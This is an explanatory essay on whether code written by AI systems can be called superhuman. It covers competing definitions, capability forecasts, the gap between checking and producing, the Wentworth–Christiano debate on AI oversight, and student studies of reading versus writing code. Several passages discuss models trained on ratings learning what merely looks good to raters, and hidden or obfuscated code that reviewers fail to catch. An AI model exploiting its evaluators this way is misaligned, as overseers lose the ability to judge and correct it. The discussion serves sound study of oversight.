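# Is AI-written code superhuman if people can read it but could not easily write it?

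## The question, and four meanings of "superhuman"

Large language models, the AI systems behind tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, write computer programs from instructions in ordinary English. A competent programmer can often follow one of these programs line by line and still doubt they could have written it. Some people call such systems superhuman programmers and others think the word absurd. Much of this disagreement arises because "superhuman" has four meanings. It can mean that a program is better than most people would write, that it is better than anyone would write, that it is no better but took far less time and money, or that nobody can judge whether it is good. Being able to read a program easily has different implications for each of these claims.

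### One line of C

Suppose the job is to decide whether a positive whole number x is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on). The obvious method is to keep halving. Starting from 8 this gives 4, 2, 1, so 8 is a power of two. Starting from 12 it gives 6 and then 3, which is odd, so 12 is not. A shorter method fits on one line of the programming language C:

`(x & (x - 1)) == 0`

Computers store numbers in binary, as rows of 0s and 1s. The & sign (AND) lines up two rows and writes a 1 only in the columns where both have a 1. For x = 8, the rows are 1000 (8) and 0111 (7). No column has two 1s, so the result is zero and the answer is yes. For x = 12, the rows are 1100 (12) and 1011 (11). Both have a 1 in the leftmost column, so the result is 1000, which isn't zero, and the answer is no.

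It works for every positive number. Subtracting 1 from a binary number turns its lowest 1 into a 0, turns all the 0s below that into 1s, and leaves the higher digits unchanged. ANDing x with x−1 therefore gives x with its lowest 1 removed. If the result is 0, x had a single 1, and the numbers with a single 1 are exactly the powers of two.

Most working programmers could probably confirm all this in a minute or so. Fewer would think of it on their own, and many who would write it immediately have seen it before. C textbooks set the underlying trick as an exercise decades before language models existed, so plenty of code that people wrote for each other is easy to follow but hard to come up with.

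The line is a piece of source code, the text of a program as people write and read it. A specification states what the program has to do, in this case "given a positive whole number, report whether it is a power of two". The line wrongly reports that 0 is a power of two, but it still meets the specification, which covers only positive numbers. A test is a run of the program on an input whose right answer is already known. In code review, a second programmer reads a change before it is added to the shared program.

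Reading code, checking it and writing it from scratch are different activities. Reading means working out from the text what a program does and why. Checking means establishing whether the program is correct, by reading it, running tests or using a machine-verified proof. Writing from scratch means producing a program that meets the specification without having seen a solution. A claim about whether someone can do this means little unless it states how much time they have and which references or tools they can use.

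A reviewer can understand what the power-of-two line is meant to do and still approve a broken version of it. Without its outer brackets, the line becomes `x & (x - 1) == 0`, which still works in Python. In C it doesn't, because C makes the comparison with zero before it does the AND, so the program answers yes for 1 and no for every other number. A tester who tries only 1 and 12 will miss the error, because both answers are right.

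A program's capable set is the people who could write one as good within a stated time and with stated resources. For the power-of-two line, that is some modest fraction of programmers given five minutes and a blank sheet of paper, but nearly all of them given five minutes and a search engine. The set also depends on what "as good" means. The halving method gives correct answers too, but it can take 63 halvings on a 64-bit number, while the short version takes one subtraction, one AND and one comparison. The capable set is far larger if only correctness matters than if speed matters too.

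Researchers sometimes use this dependence on time. One suggestion for creating a group of people who can't do a task is to take people who can and give them too little time. This is a sensible way to set up an experiment, but it also means that anyone can produce a "superhuman" result by shortening the time limit.

### Better than which people?

*From AGI to ASI (2026)*, a report on the step from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, describes current models as "already superhuman in many respects". It also raises the question "compared to which humans?" but leaves the detailed answer to others. Whether AI-written code counts as superhuman depends largely on that answer.

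In the least demanding sense, the group-relative one, a system is superhuman if it beats some named group of people. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend, began discussing "narrowly superhuman" models in this sense in 2021. The group could be crowd workers hired to rate a model's answers, or users of a programming help site. Their usual example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which seemed like it might give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, though doctors could still do better. They wanted cases like this so that people with more expertise could check whether people with less had supervised the model well.

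Critics pointed out that by this standard GPT-3 was superhuman at practically everything people can put into words, since it knew more than the average person about mechanics, chemistry and politics. One critic suggested comparing AI with the person someone would realistically turn to, such as an ordinary family doctor rather than a layman or the leading specialist. For code, that would be a programmer a company could hire, which seems a fairer comparison than either extreme.

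Whether code counts as superhuman can depend on which people it is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI (2026)* proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school or its equivalent. People and systems would get the same instructions, answer format and tools. That is a reasonable baseline for the general mental abilities the framework is meant to measure. But most people in such a sample have never written a program, so almost any code that runs would count as superhuman.

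Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI" scale, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion (2024)*, measures systems against skilled adults. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least as well as the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system at least as well as the 99th. Only the top level is called "Superhuman", and it requires a system to outperform 100% of humans. A coding system exactly as good as the median professional would therefore be only Competent on this scale, while the same code would put it far above the school-leavers' baseline.

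That top level is the best-human sense, which means better than every living person at the task. Games are the clearest cases because they have rankings and champions. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, plays better than any human. But even in games, the classification can vary by source. *From AGI to ASI* lists the earlier AlphaGo among systems that are superhuman in a single domain, while the Levels table puts it one level down, among the Virtuosos. The table's top level includes systems such as AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish.

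Programming has no world champion across all its branches, and unlike chess, it includes many small tasks with known solutions that can hardly be improved. No person or machine will write a much better power-of-two test than one subtraction, one AND and one comparison, so the best an AI system can do on that task is tie with the people who know the trick. A system could tie with the best person in every specialty, which no human could do, and still not beat the best person in any of them. To call that system superhuman, one has to either count breadth or use a different meaning of the word.

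### As good as the best, only faster

When an AI and a person do a task equally well, the speed-and-cost sense compares the hours and money each needs. Its best-known version comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, "while being much faster and cheaper".

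The formal definition requires that the company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must, on average, finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed here means how long the task takes, not how fast the agent "thinks" or types. The tasks include implementing experiments in any researcher's area of expertise, but not deciding which experiments are worth running.

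A company with 200 research engineers would need 6,000 such agents, each doing in a day what its best engineer does in a month. If the work divided up perfectly, the agents would produce 900 times as much as 200 copies of that engineer. But the definition doesn't require them to write any program that the best engineer couldn't have written, and it sets no condition on whether people can read the code, so every line could be as plain as the halving loop.

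By the end of 2025 the group had built its forecasts around a different milestone. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which represents the full automation of coding. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition compares two losses instead of measuring speed. Lifland later described the old superhuman coder as similar but "somewhat stronger".

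The group still estimates speed, though separately from the definition. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, guessed that AI was making software engineers at the leading companies about 2 times as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to roughly 20 times. The AI Futures Project also cites an internal Anthropic survey from April, in which staff estimates averaged 4 times, and a study by the evaluation organisation METR that found 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Self-reports are probably too high. The highest of these estimates for current AI, 4 times, is far below both the 20 times estimated for an Automated Coder and the 30-fold speed in the original definition.

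The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. In April 2025 Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, with very wide ranges around both. The next month they published revised model results that put the date two years later, and the new model of December 2025 put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030, mostly because coding agents had improved faster than either expected. In August the group estimated that events were running at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid 2027.

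In the latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and its guess that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. By that they mean the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. This milestone is harder than the coding one, so an Automated Coder should presumably arrive no later. However, the people who gave "superhuman coder" its most exact definition are still forecasting when such systems will arrive.

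### When people can no longer judge

The first three senses compare the machine's output with people's. The beyond-evaluation sense is about whether people can tell good output from bad when they see it.

A stricter test came out of the same 2021 discussion of narrowly superhuman models. People can teach an AI system by demonstration, writing examples for it to imitate, or by evaluation, rating what it produces. A system that learns from ratings can become better at the task than its raters, since a rater only has to recognise the better of two answers, not write one. Beating people's demonstrations is therefore a fairly low bar. The stricter test is whether the system outperforms people's evaluations, so that their ratings stop being a reliable guide to quality. Training on ratings then begins to reward whatever looks good to the raters, and people may not notice when that differs from what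 is good.

AlphaGo Zero probably passes, because top players could not reliably have recognised some of its moves as good. They can still tell who won, since the rules determine the winner and nobody needs to understand the moves to count the score. Code can be scored in a partly similar way with a test suite, but the tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, and passing them doesn't show that the program will be easy to change later.

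By this standard the power-of-two line is far from superhuman, because its proof takes only a few sentences. The same would go for any program that people can't easily write but can reliably check. Such a program is better than what they could demonstrate, but they can still evaluate it. Being able to read a program doesn't guarantee being able to check it, though. The version without the outer brackets reads almost the same as the correct one, and many people who can read it would misjudge it.

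### Who uses the word now

In December 2025 Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, announced that the tool had written all of his contributions to it over the previous thirty days. Programmers disagreed about what this showed. Some spoke of a "coding overhang", meaning that existing models could already do much more than people had learned to get out of them. Some went further and said that superhuman coders had arrived. One argument was that if Cherny gets more done by letting the tool write the code, then it is better at coding than he is. A sceptic asked whether a code editor that renames a variable in a thousand places is also better at coding than its user. Others pointed out that Cherny had a product to promote and that many of his changes may have been small.

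Both camps drew on experience. One user reported spending a few hours writing design documents with the tool, which then did weeks' worth of coding in a few hours. Another had asked it to add a way for users to resume a session after losing their connection. It couldn't find a working design, so the programmer supplied one. The tool wrote that design into its plan correctly but left the crucial step out of the code. A test caught the omission, and the tool's first repair did something that wasn't in the plan. This programmer thought a human colleague would have done far better. Others who rejected the word "superhuman" said they would accept it when the tool's changes could pass code review on a competent team without anyone guiding it.

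The two sides were partly talking about different jobs. People who called the tool superhuman generally meant that it was very fast at turning a settled design into code, while those who refused to call it that counted the design as part of the work. None of the four meanings of "superhuman" specifies which tasks count as coding.

Objections of this kind also go out of date quickly. That one concerned Claude Opus 4.5, a model now about a year old. METR rates models by the length of software task they can complete about half the time, measured in hours of a human expert's time. Opus 4.5 scored around five hours. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best model at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March METR already put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. She has reason not to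 trust the exact figure, since the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she still concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

Monperrus (2026) goes further than most and argues that the term "human-competitive" is now obsolete because AI is "superhuman at most digital tasks". He thinks the interesting question is where people are still "AI-competitive". John Koza coined "human-competitive" for results from genetic programming, a technique that breeds programs by mutation and selection, that were as good as or better than what a human expert could produce. An annual prize, the Humies, has rewarded such results since 2004. One milestone was Repairnator, a bot whose bug fixes human maintainers accepted without realising that a bot had written them.

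His answer complicates his own claim. He thinks people remain competitive where they skim well and steer efficiently, and where they are cheaper, since AI agents in some workflows already cost more than the equivalent human labour. A system that costs more than the person it replaces fails the cost half of the speed-and-cost sense of "superhuman". He seems to mean quality and throughput, which is a defensible use of the word but a narrower one than "most digital tasks" suggests.

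In *Coding is NOT solved*, the software engineer Ewerlöf (2026) rejects this whole way of talking. He grants that creating code has become much cheaper, but argues that code is a by-product of clarifying a problem, and that whoever owns software has to understand it and can't hand that job to an AI. He allows three cases where nobody needs to read the code: a quick proof of concept, software for personal use, and a cyberattack, where the risk falls on someone else. His view is compatible with nearly everything enthusiasts say about how well AI writes code, because he doesn't think writing it was the hard part.

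The table applies the four meanings to code that people can read but could not easily write.

| Meaning | Does such code qualify? | The power-of-two line |
|---|---|---|
| Group-relative | Yes, if hardly anyone in the named group belongs to the capable set | Yes against adults in general; no against programmers with a search engine |
| Best-human | Only if the capable set is empty | No, people wrote it first |
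| Speed-and-cost | Depends on the hours and money it took, which the text doesn't reveal | Hardly, since someone who knows it types it in seconds |
| Beyond-evaluation | No, if people can check it reliably; being able to read it is not enough | No, the proof is a few sentences long |

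## Theory: when checking is easier than producing

A person can confirm the power-of-two line in about a minute but might never think of it if asked to invent it. Factoring shows the same kind of gap, and there it can be quantified.

Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Finding the two factors from 8,051 alone takes longer. The simplest method is to divide by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 22 primes all leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times.

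The gap grows with the size of the numbers. Long multiplication of two six-digit numbers takes 36 single-digit multiplications, up from 4 for two-digit numbers. But factoring the product by trial division may require testing nearly all of the 78,498 primes below a million. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. Multiplying them takes a million single-digit steps, which a computer finishes in a split second. The number of divisions needed to factor their product by trial division would be more than 990 digits long.

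Trial division is only one method, though. Someone might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Mathematicians also have general methods that are far better. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September to help factor a 270-digit number. This took a lot of coordinated computing but no new algorithm.

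Calling factoring hard means claiming that every possible method is slow, and nobody has proved that. The assumption is well tested, though, and RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on it. Shor's algorithm would factor large numbers quickly, but it needs a quantum computer that nobody has built yet. In November 2026 people on social media falsely claimed that RSA had been broken, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. A day later, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported a warning from US agencies that AI companies had made discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat.

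### P and NP

Computer scientists judge a method by how its running time grows as the input gets longer. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Long multiplication runs in polynomial time, because doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. Factoring a number by trial division takes more than polynomial time, because every two digits added to the number make the worst case almost ten times as long.

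P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a reasonably short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, the answer to "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is yes, the evidence is 83, and one division checks it. Problems in NP need not be hard. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) describes them as problems whose solutions *could* be hard to find. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker that can solve the problem quickly can ignore the evidence.

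The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly find answers to every problem in NP, the class of problems whose answers it can check quickly. If P = NP, it can. Theorists have proved that NP contains a set of hardest problems, called NP-complete, and that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most of them believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, and the question has been open since 1971. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索* (2026) lists three results, from 1975, 1994 and 2008, that each rule out a family of proof techniques.

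On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-found proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The proofs show that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute a formula called the permanent. This formula takes a square table of numbers, multiplies together one number from each row and column, and adds up the products for every way of choosing them. The result doesn't settle P versus NP. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that an ordinary computer can manipulate 0s and 1s in any way, so it has more room for shortcuts than a circuit that can only add and multiply.

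The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% after these proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says it had been 97% until the same two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the conjecture that the time needed to solve certain NP-complete problems must grow exponentially with their size. So for those problems, the gap between finding a solution and checking one is smaller than many researchers had assumed.

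Even a proof that P ≠ NP would settle little about programmers. The problem concerns how the running time of the best possible method grows on the worst inputs, not how long people need for one particular case. The two are easy to confuse. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, a possible exception that had troubled number theorists for decades, do not exist. Mathematicians soon cut the proof from eight pages to five, which an expert can check in a few hours, according to 新智元. Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, said that the existence of such proofs strongly suggests P ≠ NP. That conclusion seems too strong, since a machine did find the proof, and one hard search can't show how search time grows. The proof is much better evidence about what mathematicians had overlooked.

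### Which programming problems resemble factoring

Some programming tasks fit the definition of NP. One example is deciding whether any program of at most 200 characters passes 50 given tests, each within a thousand steps. The evidence for a "yes" is a program that passes, which can be checked by running the tests.

Usually, though, people want a program that gives the right answer on every input. A single input can show that a program is wrong, as 2 does for the version without the outer brackets, but a right answer on one input doesn't show that the program is right on the others. A 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values, so a computer testing the power-of-two line on a billion of them per second would need about 585 years to try them all.

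*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) ranks tasks by the quality of their feedback and puts program testing one level below the top, because tests will eventually expose wrong code but never confirm that code is correct. The top level contains tasks where a machine can check each output outright, such as formal proofs. The short argument about the lowest 1 in a binary number is such a proof in ordinary English, and it covers every input that the 585 years of testing would.

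### Halting

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people overgeneralize from NP when they conclude that checking an answer is easier than producing one. NP is defined as a class of problems whose answers are easy to check, so if checking is easier than producing there, that may only reflect the definition. His counterexample to the general claim is the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop.

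A program halts if it eventually stops. Writing one that halts is trivial, since a single instruction to print "hello" will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether any given program halts. In rough outline, suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program halts when given its own text as input. They could then write a second program that runs the checker on whatever text it receives, loops forever if the checker outputs "halts", and stops if it outputs "runs forever". When the second program is given its own text, the checker's output is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

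This rules out a checker that works for every program, but individual cases can still be easy. A program with no loops and no calls to itself or other programs always halts. Other short programs are much harder to judge, such as one that works through every possible proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds a contradiction. Mathematicians are confident that this program will run for ever, but if they're right, they can't prove it from those axioms alone.

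Some of Wentworth's readers objected that he was comparing two different jobs. The writer chooses one convenient program, while the checker has to deal with any program that anyone might send. Similarly, it is easy to make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, such as 83 and 97. Somebody who receives only the product, 8,051, may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the writer also sends 83 and 97, the check is quick. A writer could likewise supply a proof that the program halts, and the checker would only have to check the proof. On this view, the difficulty of checking depends less on the program than on the evidence that comes with it.

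### Can a reviewer just send it back?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human ratings, replied to Wentworth that a reviewer doesn't have to judge every submission. If the task is to write a program that halts, and the submitted program searches for contradictions in arithmetic, the reviewer can say "try again". He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

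Sending code back works when reviewers know that they don't understand something, but not when they wrongly believe they do. A comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), a later post about the same disagreement, separates these two cases and calls the second the risky one, though the commenter thought it would be rare with a good reviewer. Sending code back can also lead to slower programs, because if the fastest program is obscure, a reviewer who accepts only clear code will reject it.

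Wentworth answered Christiano that review seems easy only because people let reviewers miss things. He argued that if missing an error in a scientific paper carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would consider themselves competent to review one. Christiano replied that if including an error carried the death penalty, nobody would be competent to write a paper either. He also thought that AI oversight needs only a meaningful chance of catching a problem.

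Christiano's other reply was that a claimed flaw can be demonstrated. Finding a security hole in a large program may be very hard, but once somebody points it out, others can usually see it, and if they can't, the finder can prove it by breaking in. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes a similar point in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a language model wrote an entire codebase, people would struggle to evaluate it reliably, because it might contain many subtle bugs. But if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can judge that claim much more easily than they could have found the bug.

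A failing input is short evidence that a program is wrong, but it doesn't help show that nothing is wrong. Another participant in the exchange said that repeatedly finding and fixing problems never gives anyone good reason to trust the result. That seems too strong, since it is some evidence of correctness if capable and honest critics search for a long time and find nothing. How much evidence depends on how good they are at finding flaws, which somebody has to measure separately.

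The two men also disagreed about what the lack of examples meant. Christiano wanted to see software with a vulnerability that people would struggle to recognise even after someone pointed it out. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does harm, and found that laypeople could grasp the trick fairly quickly with help. Wentworth answered that he wouldn't expect anyone to notice such vulnerabilities even if they were common, so the lack of known cases meant little. Christiano had the better argument, and one that people can test. He suggested looking for intermediate cases, where spotting the problem takes an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours, because if flaws were often practically impossible to see, some should turn up that were merely very hard to see.

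Checking can also be harder than writing even when nobody is hiding anything. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post pointed out that writers can stay within the part of a subject they understand well, while checkers have to review whatever they are given. A programmer who distrusts tricks with binary digits can write the halving loop and be sure it is correct, but has to learn how binary subtraction works to review the one-line version. AI systems have learned from far more code than any one person has read, so reviewers probably meet unfamiliar techniques more often in AI-written code than in a teammate's.

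Wentworth gave the example of a contractor who sends back a big chunk of C code. He doubted that he could verify that it did what he wanted and had no security holes. He thought formal verification, in which a machine checks a proof about the program, wouldn't solve this, because writing down exactly what he wanted in a formal language would be at least as much work as writing the code. AI has since made the proofs much easier to produce. Aaronson remarks that it is now standard for AI-found mathematical results to come with a machine-checked version. But somebody still has to judge whether the statement the machine checked is the one they wanted.

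Another researcher pointed out in reply to Wentworth that checking can be easier than producing without being easy. If a large program took three years to write, confirming that it is safe might still take a year. When given examples of products that are easy to judge, Wentworth replied that the properties people can easily verify usually leave out some that matter to them. He mentioned desks and chairs that seem fine until the owner's neck starts to hurt, and the owner works out why only after some investigation. Software has properties like this too, such as how hard it will be to change in two years.

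### Making checking cheaper

Preparation can reduce the effort of checking, which this section has so far treated as fixed. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, discusses this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, where he points out that the gap between solving and verifying varies a lot from task to task. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Wei says the same of some data-processing programs, because understanding and checking someone else's code can take as long as writing your own. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

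Someone with the answer key can immediately check an answer to a competition mathematics problem. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but anyone with a test suite that covers enough cases can check a new solution quickly, as the programming practice site LeetCode does.

Checking sometimes takes little skill, as the power-of-two example shows. A programmer who can write only the slow halving loop can still use it to test the fast line, by running both on every number from 1 to 1,000,000 and comparing the results. The version without the outer brackets would fail on the second number. But a version that kept only the last 32 binary digits of its input would pass all million tests and still report that 4,294,967,297 is a power of two, because the last 32 digits of that number are the same as those of 1. Good coverage therefore depends on somebody thinking to test large numbers.

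One of Wei's own examples has the same problem. He writes that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years to build, while any layperson can quickly verify whether it is working properly. A layperson can see that photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords or will fail when ten times as many people use it.

Wei then proposes a "verifier's law": the easier it is to check answers to a problem, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He is referring to training by trial and reward, where a quick and reliable check can score a huge number of attempts. If he is right, AI should pull ahead of human programmers first on problems with good automatic checks, where it gets the most practice. People should therefore expect to see a lot of code that they can check but couldn't have written. This would result from the training method, and would not mean that people had lost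 the ability to judge what AI systems produce.

### Does the gap make the author superhuman?

Suppose a competent programmer reads an AI-written program, understands it, satisfies themselves that it is correct, and honestly says that they could not have written it. The case against drawing any conclusion about superhuman ability goes like this:

1. The programmer can check the program but could not have produced it in the time available.
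2. People make many things that other people can judge but could not have made.
3. The people who make those things are not superhuman.
4. So something can have this property without a superhuman author.
5. So the property can't, by itself, show that the author is superhuman.

Novels illustrate the second step. Someone can read a novel in a week, see that it is good and explain why the ending works, but never be able to write one as good, even though another person did. Readers of Wentworth's 2024 post offered everyday examples, including a pepper grinder, a water bottle and a computer, which their owners can test but could not make.

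The comparison with a novel has limits. Even another great novelist would not have written that exact novel, so "could not have written it" has to mean "could not have written one as good", as it does for a program's capable set. A novel also has no specification, and judging one is partly a matter of taste, so it is a poor model for checking correctness. But the argument needs only one clear case of a person making something that others can check but not make, and the C programmers who first came up with the power-of-two trick provide one.

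When people can read code but couldn't have written it, that can be evidence that its author is superhuman, though not proof, and the strength of the evidence depends on the reader. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a beginner can follow a sample of programs by experts but couldn't have written 90% of them. The chance that the beginner couldn't have written a given program is then 90% if the author is an ordinary expert and at most 100% if the author is superhuman, so the evidence is weak. Now suppose a leading specialist could have written all but 1% of other experts' programs. A program this specialist couldn't have written is stronger evidence, because it is up to 100 times as likely to come from a given superhuman author as from a given ordinary expert.

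The best reply accepts all five steps but adds that a solution exceeds human ability if no person could have produced one as good in any realistic time, even if it seems obvious in hindsight.

A recent algorithm is a good test of this. The minimum spanning tree problem asks for the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. Researchers had spent decades looking for a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they had then verified and simplified it. Aaronson says his wife, Dana, had spent roughly two years on the problem.

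So people could check and even improve a result that they had failed to find. This doesn't prove that no person could have found it. People already had a method that used random choices, and their best method without random choices was slower by a factor of less than five for any network that could fit in a computer. They might have closed that gap in another ten years, or never. The Landau–Siegel proof raises the same doubt more strongly, because five pages is short enough to make people wonder why everyone missed it. Decades of failed attempts are fairly good evidence that a problem is beyond people's reach, but most AI-written code has no such record because no person has tried to write the same program.

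The answer also depends on which tools people may use. Nobody could realistically factor the product of two 30-digit primes by hand, but anyone with a laptop and free software can. The laptop is therefore superhuman at arithmetic compared with people using paper, though this no longer impresses anyone. For AI-written code, the natural comparison is with people who have ordinary computers, libraries and search engines but no AI. If they may use AI as well, nearly everyone could produce the code.

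On the stricter view, "superhuman" should describe only output that people cannot evaluate, because people who can no longer judge a system's output have lost some control over the system, and that seems to deserve its own word. One drawback is that the spanning-tree algorithm would not count as superhuman, even if someone could prove that no person would ever have found it.

Another problem, which the halting argument suggests, is that producing something nobody can evaluate takes no skill. A short script can replace every name in a program with random letters and add thousands of useless steps, and most reviewers won't be able to follow the result. So anyone who holds the stricter view also needs some other sign that the work is good. In Go, that sign is the final score. For software, it might be years of use without failures or a machine-checked proof, although a proof of the right statement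 would mean that people could evaluate the program.

| Position | Matter of fact | Choice about the word |
|---|---|---|
| The gap alone doesn't show superhuman ability | People make things that others can check but could not make | "Superhuman" excludes whatever a person could have made |
| Work beyond anyone's reach is superhuman, even if it is clear afterwards | No person could have made anything as good in a realistic time with the stated tools | Surpassing what people can make is enough |
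| Only work that people can't evaluate is superhuman | People can't reliably tell good work from bad, and something else shows that this work is good | Surpassing what people can make is not enough |

Anyone who uses "superhuman" in the best-human sense can hold both the first and second positions. The first position fails in the group-relative sense, which counts work that some people could have done as superhuman. The second and third positions conflict over what "superhuman" means, which no experiment will settle. Experiments can show how reliably people judge code, and estimates of how many people could have written a program can show whether anyone could.

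Such estimates have to be about people who haven't seen the answer. Once Khanna and his colleagues had published their algorithm, any good programmer who read the paper could start writing their own version. Similarly, someone who reads a clever line of code could write it themselves a minute later, and they may find it hard to remember that they couldn't have before.

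## Experiments comparing reading code with writing it

If reading and writing code were a single skill, people could usually write any program they could comfortably read. If they are separate skills, programs that people can read but not write are common, and being unable to write one is weak evidence about who did. Most of the evidence on whether the skills are separate comes from first-year students, whose teachers wanted to know why so many of them couldn't program.

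### What beginners can write

McCracken, Almstrum and colleagues (2001), in *A multi-national, multi-institutional study of assessment of programming skills*, asked 217 students at four universities to write a simple calculator. The students were finishing their first or second programming course. In one version the operator comes last, so the program has to read "3 4 +" and print 7. A second version takes ordinary sums and works strictly from left to right, and a third also handles brackets. Each student wrote one version in Java or C++, whichever their course taught, and had either an hour or an hour and a half. The teachers thought a student at the end of the first year should manage the hardest version in about an hour and a half.

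The average score was 22.9 out of 110. Many of the programs had syntax errors and so never ran. Where instructors split the marks by type, students earned 46% of the marks for style, such as comments and layout, but 3% of the marks for handling input correctly.

These scores are a rough measure. Instructors applied the marking scheme themselves, and university averages ranged from 8.9 to 43.0. At the top-scoring university, the exercise was a compulsory exam, and the instructor had given students a complete solution to a similar problem beforehand. Perhaps reading one solution helped them write another, but stricter marking elsewhere or stronger motivation could also explain the difference. The teachers also admitted that they had misjudged the exercises, since the version they thought easiest is hard for anyone who has never learned about stacks, lists in which the last item added is the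 first removed.

Low scores on code-writing tasks don't distinguish students who understand code well but can't plan a program from students who don't understand code.

### What beginners can read

A second group of teachers tried to separate these explanations by testing students without having them write code. In *A Multi-National Study of Reading and Tracing Skills in Novice Programmers*, Lister, Adams and colleagues (2004) gave students from seven countries multiple-choice questions about short pieces of code. Some questions required tracing, which means working through the code by hand, step by step, to find a variable's final value. Others stated what the code was for and asked students to pick the missing line.

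In one question, a loop works through two lists, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 1, 2, 5, 7, and students have to give the final value of a counter. The answer is 2, because the loop stops before it reaches the first position in each list. About 65% of students got this right. Among those in the second-lowest quarter overall, about 30% answered 3, which is how many numbers appear in both lists. They had apparently understood what the code seemed to be for but missed what it did, as someone might with the power-of-two line if its outer brackets were missing.

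Of the 556 students who answered all twelve questions, 27% got at least ten right and 23% got four or fewer. The bottom group averaged 24%, about what they would have scored by guessing. So some students who can't write programs probably can't read them either, and it would be wrong to blame their difficulty with writing on poor planning. Lister and colleagues thought that a student who did well on these questions but couldn't write similar code most likely had a problem-solving weakness.

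The overall average of 60% looks better than McCracken's results, but the two studies gave different tasks to different students, and choosing one of four answers is easier than writing code from scratch. More than half of the 556 students also came from one institution. To find out whether someone can read code but not write it, researchers had to test the same people on both.

### How well reading predicts writing

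Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008), in *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, compared how well 38 students read and wrote code in an exam after one semester of Java. The students had to trace code, write it, and explain in plain English what a piece of code did. A line-by-line description earned few marks, and full marks required the code's purpose, such as "it adds up the numbers in the list".

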